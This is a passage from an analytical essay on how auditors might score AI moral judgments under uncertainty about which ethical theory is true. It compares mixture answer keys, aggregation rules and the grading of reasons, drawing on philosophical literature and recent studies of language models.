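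An auditor could extend this to killing one person to save five by treating obeying an absolute ban on killing as better than anything at stake under utilitarianism, and breaking the ban as worse than anything at stake. Refraining then dominates if the credence in the ban is at least 0.5. At a credence of 0.4, neither option dominates, so an answer key that used only this rule would accept both answers, but expected choiceworthiness would require refraining at any credence above zero.

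Stochastic dominance thus avoids fanaticism and needs no exact exchange rate, though the auditor still has to assume how deontology's extremes compare with utilitarian stakes. It also leaves many cases without a single correct answer. And if two acts each have an independent 40% chance of breaking an absolute prohibition, the rule may allow each one, even though doing both carries a 64% chance of breaking it at least once. Tarsney offers a solution to this last problem but admits that it is intuitively imperfect.

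### Three meanings of "theory-laden"

People who call a standard theory-laden may mean that it makes many assumptions, that its assumptions are controversial, or that its results depend heavily on them. Whether a mixture is less theory-laden than a single theory depends on which they mean.

A mixture makes more assumptions than a single theory does. With k theories, the auditor has to choose a version of each, k − 1 exchange rates between them, k − 1 weights (since the weights sum to 1) and an aggregation rule. That makes 3k − 1 choices, or 8 for three theories and 14 for five. Scoring against a single theory takes one choice, which version of which theory to use. This count is crude, because choosing utilitarianism means accepting several claims, including that only welfare matters and that everyone's welfare counts equally. But an auditor who includes utilitarianism in a mixture still has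 to specify those claims.

The mixture's assumptions can be less controversial. Many people who reject utilitarianism would accept that it has some chance of being true. Only about a quarter of philosophers in the PhilPapers Survey endorsed the most popular of the three main theories and no other. Exact numbers are more controversial, since few people would defend a weight of 0.40 over 0.37, or insist that breaking the ban on killing is as bad as exactly ten deaths. An auditor can reduce the controversy by declaring a range for each number and scoring only the verdicts that hold across all the ranges.

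Some tests depend on their assumptions more than others. In the 100-case example, switching from a utilitarian answer key to a deontological one changes 40 answers. Changing the mixture's weights changes no answers as long as no theory has more than half the credence. If utilitarianism's credence rises above 0.5, 20 answers change. Mixtures that account for stakes can be much less stable. In the earlier audit of a judge that always refuses to kill, raising the exchange rate from 10 deaths to 80 reversed the correct answer even with 50 lives at stake.

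A mixture could be less controversial than a single theory without making fewer assumptions, so an auditor who calls it "more neutral" could be right only in the first sense. The auditor can vary the settings to measure how much the scores depend on them, but this covers only the theories and rules that somebody thought to include.

### Appropriate and right

Even if everyone accepted the mixture, an AI's score against it would not measure whether the AI's answers are right. Suppose utilitarianism is true and four judges take the 100-case test. Three each follow one theory perfectly, and the fourth always gives the mixture's answer.

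| What the judge follows | Answers that are actually right | Score on the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 100 | 80 |
| Deontology | 60 | 80 |
| Virtue ethics | 60 | 80 |
| The mixture | 80 | 100 |

The utilitarian judge is always right, but it gets the same score as two judges that are each wrong in 40 cases. Its 20 supposed errors are the cases where only utilitarianism gives the right answer. If the auditor used these scores to choose an AI adviser, they would pick the fourth judge, which is wrong in all 20 of those cases.

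The discrepancy arises because "ought" has more than one sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes what someone ought to do given all the facts, given their beliefs, and given their evidence. Jill, the physician with three drugs, ought to prescribe the perfect cure in the first sense and the safe, imperfect drug in the other two. A mixture standard extends the second or third sense to moral beliefs. But nobody would criticise another physician for prescribing the cure if that physician knew which drug it was. An AI that follows the true theory for good reasons may be in the same position, and the auditor would mark it wrong for disagreeing with the mixture.

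A defender of the mixture can reply that an auditor who doesn't know the true theory can't do any better. This seems correct for choosing the answers in the key. With the credences above, the mixture picks the more probable answer in every case, so no other key has a higher expected number of right answers.

However, the reply doesn't justify every claim the auditor might make about the score. If a judge agrees with the answer key in 80 cases, and the key is right in 80 cases, the judge could be right in anywhere from 60 to 100. The auditor can say that the judge departed from this mixture in 20 cases, but not that it made 20 moral errors. The auditor could also score only the 40 unanimous cases. The key's answers to those are all right if any of the three theories is true, but all four judges would get full marks.

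The credences may also be unreasonable. Sepielli points out that it would be absurd to excuse a Nazi's crimes because he was very confident in the moral view behind them. In Sepielli's view, what matters is how well grounded the confidence is, and moral arguments can make a claim more or less probable. For example, some philosophers oppose pushing a man in front of a trolley because of the doctrine of double effect, which treats intended harm as worse than merely foreseen harm. Refuting the doctrine would make it more probable that one ought to push him, but wouldn't prove it, because other objections could remain.

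An auditor therefore needs to defend the weights as well as report them. An answer key built from a bigot's credences would label bigoted answers appropriate, and the label would be accurate in the belief-relative sense. If the weights are defensible, the auditor can make the stronger claim that the judge's answer doesn't fit the balance of moral arguments as the auditor understands it.

### Whether moral uncertainty changes what one ought to do

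Some philosophers deny that credences in moral theories affect what a person ought to do. On this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia calls externalism, a person's obligations depend on the true moral principles and on that person's beliefs or evidence about other facts. Elizabeth Harman, Brian Weatherson and Brian Hedden defend versions of it. If they are right, calling an answer "inappropriate" under a mixture isn't an interesting criticism.

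Weatherson objects to the motive of someone who adjusts to their moral uncertainty, which is to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be. He thinks a good person cares directly about things such as a friend's suffering, and that caring about rightness as such is a kind of fetish. Harman argues that if moral beliefs determined what people ought to do, ignorance of basic moral principles would excuse wrongdoing, and she denies that it does. Hedden argues that rival moral theories can't be compared.

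The first two arguments are weaker against an audit than against a guide to living, because the auditor evaluates answers and need not claim that the AI has good motives or deserves blame. Hedden's argument applies in full to any mixture that needs a common scale.

Defenders of the mixture reply that people don't know which moral principles are true and still have to decide what to do. Someone who does what they believe is right also seems to deserve some credit for being conscientious. Abelard Podgorski adds that when a person's moral and factual beliefs are connected, a view that ignores the moral beliefs can recommend an act that is certain to be morally worse than an available alternative.

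In an invented example, Ana is evenly split between two theories. Only the first of two charities does any good under one theory, and only the second does under the other. A friend she considers infallible about ethics has written the name of the worthwhile charity in a sealed letter. Ana can send £1 to the charity named in the letter or £10 to the other one. She is certain that the £10 would be wasted, so she should send the £1.

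An externalist combines the true theory, whichever it is, with Ana's factual beliefs. Ana thinks the letter is equally likely to name either charity. Considered apart from her moral beliefs, that belief gives each payment a 50% chance of reaching the worthwhile charity. The £10 payment therefore looks ten times as good, and externalism implies that she should make it even though she knows it is useless.

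This is a serious problem for externalism as a general theory, but it rarely affects a test of moral judgment. A typical test item states the facts, for instance that five people will certainly die, so there is no factual uncertainty for moral beliefs to be connected with. For such items, the dispute is only about whether conscientiousness matters in its own right.

Externalism doesn't justify the single-theory key either. An externalist with 0.40 credence in utilitarianism still has to write the answers, and a utilitarian key would probably rest on a false theory. If externalism is true, each key is right about what the AI should have advised only where its answers happen to match the true theory's.

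### Uncertainty about the rule

An auditor who is unsure which moral theory is true will probably also be unsure which aggregation rule to use. They may then want a second rule for combining aggregation rules, a third for choosing the second, and so on. Weatherson thinks this regress is fatal to the whole project.

Sepielli replies that uncertainty about ordinary facts leads to the same regress. Someone deciding whether to build the asteroid device may be unsure whether to maximise expected value or to be more cautious, and then unsure how to settle that question. If the regress were a decisive objection, it would also undermine advice about whether to build the device.

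Sepielli accepts that rules at different levels can give different verdicts, but argues that the person deciding never experiences this as a conflict. They follow a rule if they are certain of it, and look to the next level up only when they are uncertain, because then no rule at the current level can guide them. A person who is uncertain at every level may have to act without complete guidance. Even then, he thinks the rules are likely to converge on an act, or at least to rule some acts out.

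Kira's dinner is an example of ruling out an act. Expected choiceworthiness, maximin, the trimmed mean and the highest median don't all select the same dish, but none selects the pork pie.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Philip Trammell has shown that under moderately strong assumptions the competing rules eventually converge on a ranking of the options. In a simplified example, suppose one rule puts option A ahead of B by 3 units, another puts B ahead by 1, and the auditor can't decide whether to weight the rules 60/40 or 50/50. Option A leads by 1.4 units with the first weighting and by 1 with the second, so the auditor doesn't need to choose between them. But this works only because the rules' results share a unit and both weightings are averages. If the auditor also took seriously a principle that followed the second rule alone, B would still win under it.

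Unlike a person facing a decision, an auditor can publish the results under several rules. This stops the regress for practical purposes, but the auditor still has to decide which rules to list.

### Grading reasons instead of verdicts

Suppose two AI judges both advise against killing one person to save five, the first because nobody may use a person merely as a means, and the second because the one is a citizen and the five are foreigners. Any answer key that records only verdicts gives both judges the same mark, however many theories it combines.

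This is one attraction of the alternative Snoswell and colleagues propose. They think different methods of combining moral judgments will produce different results, with no way to choose between them. Drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, they would instead ask whether an AI is the kind of agent that people with different moral views could cooperate with. Such an agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes only reasonable mistakes. In their survey, 27 of the 69 papers assessed the quality of models' reasons, but none tested whether those reasons produced the verdicts.

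Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, graded five parts of moral reasoning separately. They asked models and people to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation, weight them, explain why they matter, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. In each of two experiments, a separate group of nearly 600 members of the public compared pairs of answers on all five parts. The first experiment used 12 dilemmas from published research, and the second used 12 new scenarios without the morally loaded language that might signal which details matter.

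The table shows how often raters would prefer each model's answer to that of a person without philosophical training when judging how well the answers pick out the relevant features. The percentages are probabilities converted from the study's statistical estimates.

| Model | Published dilemmas | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| GPT-o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
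| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard tests overestimate models because the test's author has already picked out what matters. The change in direction supports this conclusion, although the differences are modest and the models are several generations old. The comparison also somewhat disadvantaged the models, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each scenario but used each model's first answer.

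The second experiment also included professional philosophers, whose answers did no better than other people's on any of the five measures. Perhaps philosophers have no special skill at this kind of reasoning, or perhaps the raters, who were not philosophers, didn't recognise it. Either way, the standard was whatever the raters found convincing, and they brought their own unrecorded moral views to that judgment.

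### Why reasons need a theory too

Haas and colleagues rely on a similar idea in their 2026 *Nature* roadmap for testing moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news outlet, the roadmap distinguishes moral performance, or producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, or producing them because of morally relevant considerations. Researchers would test for competence by varying the details of a case and seeing which ones change the AI's answer. For example, lying to a spouse is more acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but not if it happens on a Monday.

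Ethical theories agree that some details, such as whether an act happens on a Monday, are morally irrelevant. They disagree about many others, such as whether a harm results from acting or from failing to act. A test that penalises an AI for responding to this difference favours utilitarianism, while one that penalises it for ignoring the difference favours deontology. The roadmap recognises that morality varies between cultures and suggests developing culturally specific tests, but someone would still have to decide what matters in each culture.

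In their August 2026 position paper, *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues argue that researchers can't grade moral reasoning properly without explicit normative theory. They separate two tasks, and a model can succeed at either one while failing at the other. In the "value problem", a model has to reproduce the pattern of moral judgments in some population. In the "norm problem", it is given a moral question and a particular theory, and has to reach a judgment and justify it by a valid argument from that theory's principles.

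They give the example of a questionnaire that measures how much weight a model gives to harm. Utilitarians, Kantians and virtue ethicists all care about harm, so a high score doesn't show which theory's principles the model would apply, or whether it could apply any of them correctly.

Kierans and colleagues also criticise MoReBench, which grades reasoning against experts' criteria. They argue that without an agreed account of how each theory applies to a case, it is hard to tell whether a model misunderstands a principle or understands it but misapplies it. They want experts to write out each theory's principles and how to apply them correctly, in a form that many tests could share. They found no existing benchmark that meets all their requirements for such grading.

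Even when graders agree on principles, their grades can depend on how they word their criteria. Zhu and Lazar matched 5,181 pairs of criteria in which an expert and a model made the same or a closely related point, then applied both to the same answers. The answers met 81.4% of the experts' criteria and 89.4% of the models'. The experts often included an extra demand, for example by requiring something to be both "suitable and humane". Models also leave out reasons that they can supply when asked, so a missing reason doesn't show that the model was unaware of it. GPT-5.4's own list of criteria covered 88% of the experts', but its answers to the same cases scored 68.2.

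The timing of the question matters too. In the study of trolley dilemmas mentioned earlier, *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, the models' reasoning before a decision was more deontological and their explanations afterwards were more consequentialist, according to *Language Model Moral Competence*, MINT Lab's overview of this research. An auditor who graded only the explanations could mistake a deontological model for a consequentialist one.

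General-purpose criteria can also contain moral assumptions. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) grade models' ethical reasoning on analytic quality, breadth, depth, consistency and decisiveness. Someone who thinks a dilemma has no right answer could reasonably object to the decisiveness criterion, since it may penalise a model for saying so.

Researchers who graded reasons as Kierans and colleagues recommend would need fewer assumptions than a mixture requires. They would have to choose the theories and a version of each, but not exchange rates, weights or an aggregation rule. Their results would be statements such as "this is a valid Kantian argument for refraining". In many dilemmas, however, a valid utilitarian argument will support the opposite conclusion. An auditor who wants to say which argument the AI should have followed must choose a theory or weight the theories against each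 other.
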